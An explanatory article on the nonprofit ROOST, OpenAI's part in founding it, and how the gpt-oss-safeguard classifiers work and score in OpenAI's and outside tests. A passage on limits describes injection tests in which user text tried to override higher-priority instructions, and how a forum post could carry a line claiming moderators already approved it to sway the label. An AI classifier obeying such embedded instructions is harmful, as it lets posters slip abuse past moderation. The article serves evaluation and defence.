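# OpenAI, ROOST and open safety classifiers

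## ROOST and OpenAI's part in founding it

Robust Open Online Safety Tools, or ROOST, is a US nonprofit that builds and maintains free, open source safety software for online platforms. It launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with OpenAI as one of its founding partners. In October 2025 OpenAI released through ROOST two language models called gpt-oss-safeguard, which classify text under rules that the user writes. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Because OpenAI helped fund ROOST, a small forum or game studio considering the models needs to decide how much weight to give ROOST's assessment of them.

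### The problem

Any service that lets strangers post text or images will eventually have to find and remove some of it. The largest companies write their own software for this. Everyone else does without or buys it from a vendor, which has its own risks. In *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, a Platformer article on ROOST's launch, Casey Newton described Smyte, a startup that scanned customers' sites for abuse, harassment and spam. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and shut off its customers' access half an hour after announcing the deal. Discord, a chat service that had used Smyte, had to build a replacement from scratch. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, who went on to chair ROOST's board, told Newton that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same tools, all of them proprietary.

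Newton compared this with computer security, where most companies also wrote their own defences until free tools such as Snort (which detects intrusions) and OpenSSL (which encrypts traffic) spread in the 1990s. The comparison fits code better than models. Anyone who finds a hole in OpenSSL can submit a patch, but fixing a weakness in a classifier may take retraining, and anyone who downloads the classifier can privately test wording to find what evades it.

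The shortage matters most in child protection. ROOST wrote in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that software for spotting new child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has often been too expensive for small organisations and hard to get at all. A few companies file the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers file too few or none. ROOST attributes this largely to missing tools. That is plausible, but providers that preferred not to look for CSAM would also file few or no reports.

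### Classifiers and how to score them

Platforms search for harmful material in two main ways. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of known abusive material. It works well on this material but cannot recognise anything new. A safety classifier is a model that labels content as belonging or not belonging to a harmful category. It can catch a threat or an image that nobody has seen before, but it makes mistakes. The policy is the set of written rules that define a violation.

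Suppose 10,000 posts arrive in a day and 100 of them break the policy. A classifier correctly flags 80 of those 100, but also wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless posts.

- Recall is the share of real violations that it flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags: 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are violations: 80 out of 278, or about 29%.

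A classifier with a false-positive rate of only 2% can still send moderators a queue in which seven posts out of ten are harmless, because violations are rare. On a test set of 5,000 violations and 5,000 harmless posts, the same classifier will flag 4,000 of the violations and 100 of the harmless posts, for a precision of about 98%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common violations were in the test data, and developers' test sets usually contain a much higher share of violations than real traffic does.

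### The launch and the money

The Institute of Global Politics at Columbia University incubated ROOST. The project's press release of 10 February, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025), lists nine founding partners. Four are technology companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and the game platform Roblox), four are philanthropic or nonprofit organizations (the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, AI Collaborative and the Project Liberty Institute), and the ninth is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Other launch partners included Mozilla, Wikimedia, Bluesky, Hugging Face and Microsoft. Platformer noted at the time that Meta, Reddit and Snap had not joined.

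ROOST announced that it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, and Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported the same figure. In *Launching ROOST*, a thank-you letter from just after the summit, ROOST's president, Camille François, put the initial funding at $28 million, which is compatible with the announcement. Either figure comes to about $7 million a year.

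### What "founding partner" meant for OpenAI

OpenAI helped fund ROOST. Platformer named it among the funders, and Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* reported that the partner companies were supplying both the funding and the technical expertise to build the tools. The amount OpenAI gave is not public because ROOST published only a total, without a breakdown by donor. There is also no public figure for the staff time OpenAI contributed.

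François thanked three OpenAI employees by name, along with the company's safety and engineering teams. One of the three, Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, appeared on stage at the launch. In late 2025, ROOST set up a Technical Design Committee, whose eight members include Sam Toizer, the head of OpenAI's safety product team. Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, wrote in *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee* that members would serve 18 months, help make critical technical decisions and evaluate plans for future tools.

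OpenAI had no seat on the first full board, which ROOST announced on 22 December 2025. Other founding companies did better, to judge by the board and committee lists in ROOST's *Meet Our Team*:

| Company | First board | Technical committee | Main technical contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | Clint Smith, co-chair | One engineer, who worked at Bluesky when appointed | Osprey, a rules engine |
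| Google | Vincent Courson | None | A CSAM detection service that connects to ROOST's review software |
| Roblox | None | Naren Koneru, co-chair | Models for voice safety, chat risks and personal data |
| OpenAI | None | Sam Toizer | gpt-oss-safeguard and two later releases |

In *Becoming a Founding Partner of Open Source Initiative* (2025), Roblox announced its co-chair role along with the partnership. ROOST has since added three directors, including the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa.

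OpenAI's most visible contribution is what it has released:

- 29 October 2025: gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI and ROOST unveiled together at the Paris Peace Forum, according to ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025).
- 24 March 2026: a set of teen safety policies that developers can feed to gpt-oss-safeguard as prompts, published in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).
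- 16 November 2026: an image classifier for CSAM that connects to Coop, ROOST's free review software, with a model card by OpenAI (2026) on its performance and limits.

OpenAI and ROOST worked together on the October release. ROOST described months of shared technical work, and OpenAI gave the same account in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. At the same time, the two organisations started the ROOST Model Community, a public repository and forum for people who use open models in safety work. In December they ran a hackathon in San Francisco with Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

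### Discord's Osprey, for comparison

Discord contributed Osprey, a rules engine that checks a stream of events, such as logins, messages and account changes, against rules written by a safety team and acts when a rule matches. A rule might suspend any account less than an hour old that has sent the same link to fifty strangers. Discord built Osprey for its own service, where it helps screen hundreds of millions of actions, according to Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*. ROOST announced the tool in July 2025 and released a first version in October. It then led contributors from several organisations in turning the code into a stable release, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*.

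Osprey has at least one large user outside the company that wrote it, the social network Bluesky. ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* reports that Osprey processes over 45 million events a day there and triggers more than 100,000 enforcement actions, or about one for every 450 events. These figures don't show how many of the actions were correct. ROOST's figures have also varied. Shen had earlier written of hundreds of millions of events a day at "organizations like Bluesky", while the announcement of version 1.0 gave a total of over 50 million.

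ROOST now runs Osprey as an open project, and outside engineers can read the code, change it and decide what the next version does. Users can also run and retrain the gpt-oss-safeguard models under a permissive licence (Apache 2), and ROOST stresses that nobody can withdraw what OpenAI has released. But a successor would have to come from OpenAI or someone else with the means to train one. The November image classifier gives users less freedom. It is free of charge, but organisations must apply and be approved before they can use it. It came a year after Shen reported "repeated pleas" from users for a classifier of new CSAM under an open licence.

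### Independence

The worry about ROOST's funding is that it builds tools for catching harmful material, some of it made with its sponsors' products, and tells other organisations which models are worth using when some of those models come from its sponsors. This worry is narrower than it would be for a regulator, since ROOST has no power over OpenAI and does not regulate anyone.

ROOST drew criticism within a day of its launch. The essay *Roost Must Prove Itself Good. That's a Reasonable Request*, posted on 11 February 2025, said the launch "feels a lot like a reputation washing exercise". It argued that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord had all received bad press over weak moderation and could easily afford to fix their own services, and that they might later use a shared nonprofit to shield themselves from liability and excuse their failures. It also objected that free tools still need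 servers, which the same companies or their allies would rent out, and asked whether the money would do more good if it went to human moderators or smaller communities. It quoted the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's reaction to the launch: "Satire is dead. Truly." But the essay acknowledged that ROOST's leaders had sound records and that the project "may yet prove itself".

ROOST's statements about how it is run stress its independence. François wrote in the launch letter that ROOST "is not a corporate membership organization" and pointed to the philanthropies among its founders. In *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, François said that the directors would "anchor the organization's independence". ROOST is a public charity under US tax law and calls itself a "global independent nonprofit". It also left platforms to write their own content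 rules, which limits how far a sponsor could use ROOST to decide what people may say. That division has since become somewhat less clear, because ROOST's plans now include sample policies and OpenAI's March 2026 release consisted of policies, though platforms are free to rewrite them.

The evidence suggests that the founding companies do not formally control ROOST. Two of the ten members of the first board worked for founding companies, and neither worked for OpenAI. ROOST has closer ties to Google, where François, Shen and the chief operating officer, Anne Bertucio, all worked, according to the staff biographies on ROOST's *Meet Our Team*. The critics' point about motive is harder to settle. Bluesky's use of Osprey shows that the project has produced more than good press, but the founding companies could have wanted both a useful tool and a better reputation.

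OpenAI could also influence ROOST without votes, through money and the supply of models, and the evidence for this is mixed. When gpt-oss-safeguard came out, ROOST reported that in its own testing the model was "skillful at understanding different policies". The announcement gave no figures, so the claim is best read as a partner's endorsement. But ROOST has since welcomed competing safety models from Mistral, Zentropi and Musubi into the Model Community on its blog.

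ROOST's leaders have also criticised OpenAI in public, though gently. With three others, François and Shen wrote *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), which praised the company for publishing the test results of its image classifier but said that it should be expected to investigate why the classifier missed more images of Black children. The criticism drew on numbers that OpenAI had disclosed. On 10 November 2026 ROOST announced a study of how accurate CSAM detection tools are, led by Rebecca Portnoff, its first scientific fellow, who sits on the technical committee with OpenAI's Toizer. OpenAI and Google both supply such tools, so an honest ranking could embarrass two of the companies that founded ROOST.

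## How gpt-oss-safeguard works and how it did in OpenAI's tests

To build a conventional safety classifier, developers collect thousands of examples, label each one safe or unsafe under a policy, and train a model on the labels. The model isn't given the policy itself, and learns whatever distinguishes the safe examples from the unsafe ones. OpenAI offers classifiers of this kind through its Moderation API and says they can be accurate, fast and cheap to run. But collecting the examples takes time and money, and developers have to retrain the model whenever the policy changes.

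gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy as ordinary text with every request, so changing a rule means editing a document. OpenAI suggested a gaming forum as one possible user, with a policy on posts that discuss cheating. Suppose the forum bans offers of cheats and requests for them, but lets players complain about cheaters. "Where can I get an aimbot?" and "I reported three aimbots last night" share their most telling word, and a conventional classifier would need many labelled examples of both to learn the difference. A written policy can state it in a sentence. If the forum later decides to allow cheats in single-player games, it adds another sentence.

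### One request, step by step

The forum starts by writing its policy. A tutorial called *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* has a template with definitions of key terms, a list of what violates the policy, a list of what does not, and four to six short labelled examples. Policy writers should avoid soft qualifiers such as "usually", which make the rules ambiguous. According to the tutorial, early testing found that policies worked best at 400 to 600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 300 to 450 words, though the models can give reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens. A policy can also be a single rule, like the sample in Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California San Diego, which prohibits requests for credentials or secret keys.

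The forum's software then puts the policy and one post into a request. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested the 20b model using OpenAI's official layout, in which a system message sets the reasoning effort, a developer message holds the policy, and a user message holds the content. The effort can be low, medium or high, and higher effort generally means a slower answer.

The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the post reads "Message me for a wallhack that survives Tuesday's patch", it might write that a wallhack lets players see through walls, that the author is offering one, and that the policy bans such offers. The label follows in a separate part of the output, and its form depends on the instructions. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation for its wrapper around gpt-oss-safeguard describes an added instruction that makes each reply end in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

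A one-word verdict gives the forum no score threshold to adjust. Conventional classifiers usually return a score between 0 and 1, so a platform that wants to catch more violations can lower the score at which it acts. The forum instead has to reword the policy or add a third label that sends unclear posts to a human.

The model labels the post, and the forum decides whether to delete it, warn its author or do nothing. Moderators can also read the model's reasoning. If the model keeps wrongly flagging complaints about cheaters, for example, the reasoning may show which phrase in the policy caused it. OpenAI writes on the model's Hugging Face page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, that the raw reasoning is for developers and safety staff, not general users.

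### Safety Reasoner

The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI built for its own products. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement fine-tuning, a method that rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. The model receives a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning and gives a label. If the label matches the judgment of human experts, the model earns a reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. OpenAI reports that this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a judgment, and that reasoning helps the models apply policies written after training.

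Human labels therefore still matter, but they teach the model a general skill that applies to many policies. The model presumably also picks up some of the experts' habits in reading rules, so a forum whose moderators read its rules more loosely than OpenAI's experts would need to say so in its policy. OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard an open-weight implementation of the same approach. It has not disclosed how many expert labels it used, or whether the two tools share training data.

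Safety Reasoner is expensive to run, so OpenAI does not apply it to everything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first flag content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they flag. OpenAI tunes these classifiers for high recall because anything they miss never reaches Safety Reasoner.

Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles a million messages a day and the fast classifier passes 2% of them to Safety Reasoner, which then has 20,000 to review. Safety Reasoner can remove the fast classifier's false alarms, but it doesn't see the violations that the fast classifier misses. Also suppose the fast classifier catches 95% of violations and Safety Reasoner correctly labels 90% of those. The system then catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of all violations.

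OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so that the user gets a quick response and the company can still step in if the check finds a problem. For image generation and the video generator Sora 2, the checks run in real time and block unsafe outputs. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power.

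A small forum could copy this arrangement, but it would need its own first filter. Without labelled examples to train one, it might use a keyword list, which would catch "aimbot" but miss new slang. A forum with a few thousand posts a day may be better off sending every post to gpt-oss-safeguard.

### What OpenAI released and what it kept

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI published the weights of both models as a "research preview". Anyone may use, modify and deploy them, including commercially, under the Apache 2.0 licence and OpenAI's usage policy for the gpt-oss models. Both are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose open-weight models, and handle only text.

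The larger model has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, and OpenAI says it fits on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. The smaller one has 21 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion per token and responds faster. The release also included a technical report, a guide to writing policies, a sample policy and a "golden set" of reference labels, according to the project's introductory page, *Download gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on Hugging Face*.

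OpenAI did not release Safety Reasoner itself, the expert-labelled training data, or the full set of policies it applies to its own products. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the original training or check what went into it.

ROOST helped to identify what developers needed, tested the models and worked on the documentation. SafetyKit, Tomoro and Discord also took part in early testing. ROOST announced that the public could now examine a model already used in "some of the most consequential products for safety". OpenAI more modestly describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a public version of an internal method. Its test results list Safety Reasoner, the related system that OpenAI itself uses, as a separate model with a higher score on the internal test.

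More than a year after the preview, OpenAI does not appear to have released a newer version of gpt-oss-safeguard. In April 2026, its Hugging Face page listed only the original two safeguard models. The company's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes GPT-5.6 and several GPT-6 models but no successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. The CSAM classifier that followed on 16 November is a separate tool for images.

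### The test with several policies at once

OpenAI published its results for both models in a technical report, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). In the main test, which was internal, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once, asked it to classify a text under all of them, and counted the answer as correct only if every label matched the reference labels. This score is called exact match. The table also includes two public test sets, discussed below.

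| Model | Several policies, exact match | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A model can score 46.3% and still get most individual labels right, because an answer counts as correct only if every label is right. Suppose the forum has seven policies, covering cheating, harassment, spam and so on, and the model is right 90% of the time on each, with independent errors. The chance that it gets all seven right is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

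OpenAI did not say how many policies the test used, so nobody outside the company can calculate the accuracy for each policy from the overall score. If errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would imply an accuracy of about 90% per label with seven policies, or about 77% with three. Errors tend to cluster on difficult texts, and if they did so here, the same score would imply a lower accuracy per label.

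The comparison between models is easier to interpret because OpenAI gave all six the same test. Fine-tuning raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points over plain gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller model's by 11.5. These substantial gains give developers who already run gpt-oss for moderation a good reason to try the specialised version.

The result against gpt-5-thinking deserves more caution. OpenAI called it "especially surprising", given how small the safeguard models are. The 120b model led by 3.1 points, but the 20b model led by only 0.4. OpenAI didn't publish the number of test items or a margin of error for this test. If the test had 1,000 items, each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a lead of 0.4 could easily be chance. The comparison is also dated, because OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

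It is also unclear how well the results would carry over to a platform with its own rules. OpenAI ran the test internally and did not say whether the policies in it were new to the safeguard models or resembled those in their training. If they were similar, the models may have beaten gpt-5-thinking partly because they were familiar with how OpenAI writes and applies rules. A gaming forum's rule on wallhacks would be a harder test of the claim that the models can apply any policy.

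Exact match also doesn't distinguish between types of error. Missing a harassing post, which leaves a user exposed, counts as a failure just as much as flagging a harmless one, which takes a moderator a minute to review. A platform would want recall and precision for each policy, and OpenAI published neither.

### Two public test sets

For the public sets OpenAI reported F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

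F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A classifier that flags every post has perfect recall, but when violations are rare, its precision and F1 are poor.

F1 also depends on how common violations are. The classifier in the earlier example has an F1 of 42% when one post in a hundred breaks the policy, and 88% on the test set where half the posts do. The scores of around 80% in OpenAI's table therefore can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a moderator would see on a real platform.

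The first set is a moderation dataset OpenAI released with a research paper in 2022. OpenAI used its internal policies for this test, adapting one to reflect later changes. Both safeguard models scored 82.9% and Safety Reasoner scored 82.8%, a difference OpenAI says is not statistically significant. The second set, ToxicChat, consists of questions people asked an open-source chatbot. For this test, OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt based on its policies, and both Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher than the safeguard models.

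Fine-tuning improved accuracy on these sets by about 2.5 points for the larger model and 4 for the smaller, much less than on the internal test. Some of the difference arises because the internal test requires every label to be right, which turns a modest improvement per label into a large one overall. In the example with seven policies, the larger model's rise from 32.5% to 46.3% would correspond to a rise from about 85% to 90% on each label. The internal test may also have suited the safeguard models better, but we can't tell from OpenAI's figures how much each explanation contributes.

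The smaller model matched the larger one on the 2022 set and beat it by 0.6 points on ToxicChat. It trailed only on the internal test, by 2.7 points. For a forum paying for its own hardware, these results favour starting with the 20b model and switching to the larger one only if the 20b model performs poorly on the forum's own policy.

The table includes no conventional classifier, so it lacks the comparison a platform most needs when deciding whether to collect labels or write a policy. OpenAI discussed that comparison but gave no figures for it.

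### Limits

OpenAI said that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from a policy alone, but it gave no figures for the difference. It recommended considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. That advice makes sense for a large platform with one stable, high-stakes rule and years of past decisions to train on. The gaming forum has no such archive, and cheating methods would change before it could label 20,000 posts about them.

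The models are also slow and expensive to run compared with a small classifier, because they generate a passage of reasoning for every post. OpenAI warned that this makes it hard to cover all the content on a platform, but published no timings. Researchers are trying to make this kind of reasoning faster. *LPG* (2026) describes a guardrail that compresses its reasoning about the policy into a few internal steps. *RealGuard* (2026) uses a related technique and reports decisions in 27 to 57 milliseconds, at least 12 times faster than a guardrail that writes out its reasoning. Neither result is for gpt-oss-safeguard itself.

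OpenAI did not train the models to make their reasoning look acceptable, because it wants developers to be able to see how the models reach a decision. Training the reasoning directly could teach a model to write what its trainers like to read. Without that training, the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that reflects neither OpenAI's policies nor the developer's. ROOST had promoted the models partly on their ability to explain their decisions. A moderator can use the explanation as a starting point, but should check it against the policy before quoting it to a user who appeals a ban, because it may cite a rule the forum doesn't have.

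The models also have a less prominent weakness with posts that contain instructions. OpenAI trained them to put system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. It then tested whether a user message could trick a model into writing a phrase the developer had forbidden. The larger safeguard model resisted 78.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for plain gpt-oss-120b. In a similar test, where a user message tried to override the system message, the smaller model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI said more research was needed to explain the decline.

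OpenAI considered this less important for models that end users do not talk to. But a forum's users write the posts that the model classifies, and a user could add a line claiming that the moderators have already approved the wallhack. The tests do not show how often such a line would change a label, but they give a forum reason to try one before relying on the model.

### Scores that do not measure detection

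Most of the technical report covers how the models behave as chatbots rather than as classifiers. OpenAI advises against using them as chatbots, but it tested them in that role because anyone can download the weights and use them that way. Readers can easily mistake these results for measures of how well the models detect harmful content.

The scores for a category called "sexual/minors" are the easiest to misread. They measure how often the models' replies to requests for forbidden material were not unsafe, rather than how often the models detected sexual content involving children. OpenAI sent the requests and used other language models to grade the replies. Both safeguard models scored 0.990 in the standard test, meaning that 99% of the replies were not unsafe. In a harder test built from longer, more realistic conversations, the 120b model scored 0.945 and the 20b model scored 0.967.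 A chatbot that refused every request would score 1.0, even if it could not tell an abusive message from a harmless one.

The language results have the same problem. OpenAI tested the models in 14 languages using MMMLU, a translated exam of general knowledge. At the highest reasoning effort, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. That gap should concern any platform with Yoruba-speaking users, but OpenAI stressed that the exam does not directly assess classification under a policy, so the models could be better or worse at recognising a threat in Yoruba than at answering exam questions in it.

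OpenAI published no score for how well gpt-oss-safeguard classifies child-safety content in any language. The model card for its November 2026 image classifier reports detection results, but that model does a different job. A platform that wants to use gpt-oss-safeguard to find grooming in chat messages cannot learn from OpenAI's report how many cases the model would miss.

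## Tests of gpt-oss-safeguard by outside researchers

Three groups of researchers published tests of gpt-oss-safeguard in 2026, and its scores ranged from 0% to almost 99%. It did well at judging whether a short text was harmful but badly with long policies whose rules modify one another. It also missed about half of the improper requests hidden in ordinary professional work. None of the tests used a real platform's traffic.

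### Policies with many rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test. Researchers from ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and the University of Melbourne used language models to write 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, on subjects such as fraud, privacy and sexual content. Each conversation came with three policies, for a total of 3,000. The model being tested had to list every rule the conversation broke, on average between five and seven.

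- **Separate rules.** The simplest policies had about 16 rules each. Roughly half of these shared the conversation's topic but did not apply to anything in it.
- **Exceptions and conditions.** The next policies kept those rules and added about 13 more. An exception can excuse a breach, and a condition can turn acceptable behaviour into one.
- **Unfamiliar frameworks.** The hardest policies had about 33 rules with the same kinds of links between them, written in an invented vocabulary. A model could not fall back on what it already knew about privacy or fraud.

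In one example, a user handling personal data mentions a deadline and an impatient editor. Those details trigger an exception that waives one of the rules but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers approve. The chatbot doesn't do this, so the correct answer lists the exception as violated.

The table shows how often each model found exactly the right set of broken rules.

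| Model | Method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Unfamiliar frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
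| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

Zhang and colleagues also counted individual mistakes, and their figures imply that the 120b model made about one per conversation under a policy of 16 rules, so the 38.6% for separate rules is less bad than it sounds.

The fall to 2.0% is larger than the extra rules alone would explain. A longer policy gives a model more chances to make mistakes, but if errors were independent, the added rules would have lowered the score only to about 18%. The model made somewhere between three and seven mistakes per conversation. The exceptions and conditions also added about 1,200 tokens, twice the upper limit of the 400 to 600 that early testers recommended for a whole policy.

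When asked about one rule at a time, the 120b model went back to making about one mistake per conversation. The researchers had already grouped each rule with the exceptions and conditions that affected it, so the model only had to apply the exceptions, not find them. GPT-5.5 gained much less on average, and on separate rules it did worse this way, finishing barely ahead of the 120b model. The safeguard models seem able to read a single rule well enough, but they have trouble tracking how 30 rules affect one another.

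Policies for these models should therefore use self-contained rules. Suppose rule 4 of the gaming forum's policy bans offers of cheats, rule 11 exempts single-player games, and rule 15 cancels the exemption for paid cheats. The model has to combine three rules to judge one post. The forum could instead write a single rule against offering any cheat for a multiplayer game or a paid cheat for any game. If the forum has a separate section for single-player games, its software can also choose the right version of the rule before calling the model.

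The forum could go further and send each rule in its own request. A policy of 16 rules then needs 16 calls for every post, and each call includes the post again and generates new reasoning. The calls can run in parallel, so the answer need not take 16 times as long, but the forum still pays for all of them.

The results don't look biased, although ByteDance sells AI models that compete with OpenAI's and so has a motive to publish a test that an OpenAI product fails. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first overall, and ByteDance's Doubao model came fifth of the ten general models. A bigger concern is that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the policies. A majority vote among language models decided which rules each conversation broke. Human experts checked a random sample and agreed with more than 90% of it. The remaining errors would lower every model's score, and the method may favour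 models that interpret rules the way those three do. Zhang and colleagues did not test people on the same task, so we don't know how a trained moderator would have scored.

### Plainly harmful texts

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested an easier task, classifying text as harmful or harmless. They compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false positives, speed and cost. Of the two safeguard models, they tested only the 20b. None of the three researchers sells such a system. The main test had 1,400 requests to a chatbot, with 100 in each of 11 harmful categories and 300 harmless ones. A companion test had 1,300 requests paired with responses. The researchers deliberately left out borderline cases.

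| System | Recall, requests | Recall, responses | False-positive rate, requests | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 94.9% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 94.6% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| omni-moderation | 74.1% | 69.9% | 2.3% | 0.34 |

These figures compare gpt-oss-safeguard with classifiers that have fixed categories, which OpenAI did not do in its own report. The 20b model easily beat omni-moderation, the free classifier in OpenAI's Moderation API. But Qwen3Guard, a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen team, caught about six percentage points more of the harmful requests than the 20b model, in less than half the time.

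Qwen3Guard's lead depends partly on how Waibl and colleagues ran their tests. The model can label a text "controversial", and they counted that label as harmful. If that label doesn't count as harmful, Qwen3Guard's recall on requests drops to 82.3%, below the 20b model's. The researchers also ran Qwen3Guard on their own rented hardware but reached the 20b model over a network, which adds some delay to its responses.

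The false-positive rate of zero was measured on 300 harmless everyday requests and is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%. On a platform with 9,900 harmless posts a day, a 1.3% rate would mean nearly 130 false alarms daily. The paper also doesn't state which policy the 20b model received. The model's score is therefore evidence that it recognises familiar harms, but little evidence of how well it follows a platform's own rules.

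### The "Harm to Minors" score

One of the 11 categories covers endangering, exploiting or sexualising people under 18. The 20b model flagged 96.2% of the requests and 97.4% of the responses in this category. Each figure is based on about 100 items, which gives 95% intervals of 90% to 98% for requests and 92% to 99% for responses.

Both figures leave out replies that contained no readable verdict. Each run over the whole set of requests produced about nine of these, nearly all because the model refused to classify the text. Counting all nine as misses would lower the model's overall recall by less than one point. A platform still needs a rule for such replies, and the safest is to send the post to a human.

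A score of 96% is less impressive when compared with the other systems' scores. This was the easiest category in the request test, with an average of 90.6% across all 24 systems. Thirteen of them scored higher than the 20b model, though the differences were often small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's older omni-moderation caught 95.0% of the requests but only 79.0% of the responses.

The minors category is also limited as a test because it has no hand-written requests, the kind that the 20b model missed most often in the other categories. There, the model caught 81.7% of hand-written requests, compared with 92.9% of those from existing datasets and 90.5% of generated ones. The researchers chose not to write requests about minors by hand for ethical reasons. They took 30 from existing datasets and had an uncensored language model generate the other 70, which a second model filtered and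 a third rephrased. Two of the researchers then approved every request.

The requests are also addressed to a chatbot, and their purpose is obvious. An adult grooming a child writes to the child, hides the purpose, and may approach the child gradually over weeks of friendly messages. The category contains no such conversations. It also has no matching harmless texts about children, such as a parent's question about puberty or a teenager's report of abuse, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would flag people who need help. The score is decent evidence that the 20b model recognises an explicit request for help in abusing a child, but not that it can find grooming in chat.

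### Harm inside ordinary work

*SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice one improper demand in a long and otherwise normal assignment. The team, from two University of California campuses and eBay, wrote 275 such assignments for AI agents. One assignment was to write a legal memo on whether a company broke children's privacy law, but to play down the risks so that the law firm keeps the client. The instructions were on average at least seven times as long as those in six earlier safety tests.

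The 20b model, using a policy written for the test, flagged 50.5% of the assignments, and Qwen3Guard flagged 10.9%. Waibl and colleagues compared the same two models and found the opposite ranking. Qwen3Guard has fixed categories meant for harms such as violence or hate speech, and misleading a client about legal risk fits poorly into them, whereas the 20b model was given a definition of the harm. This is the best outside evidence for OpenAI's idea that a model given written rules can handle harms that a conventional classifier was not trained on.

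Even so, it missed half of the improper assignments. Its recall varied from 83.3% in the information sector to 30.3% in government, but those sectors had only 24 and 33 assignments, so the exact figures are uncertain. Zhou and colleagues gave similar definitions to three general models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which caught between 88% and 92%. The comparison between the two specialised models covers only recall, so it doesn't show how many proper assignments either would flag.

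### How this compares with OpenAI's results

Outside tests support some of OpenAI's statements. OpenAI said that dedicated classifiers could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and Qwen3Guard did so on familiar harms. OpenAI also reported that gpt-oss-safeguard outperformed the plain gpt-oss models from which it was fine-tuned. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, plain gpt-oss-20b caught only 61.9% of harmful requests and gave no usable verdict on a fifth of all requests. The gap between the plain and fine-tuned models probably overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because the plain model received a generic one-line prompt.

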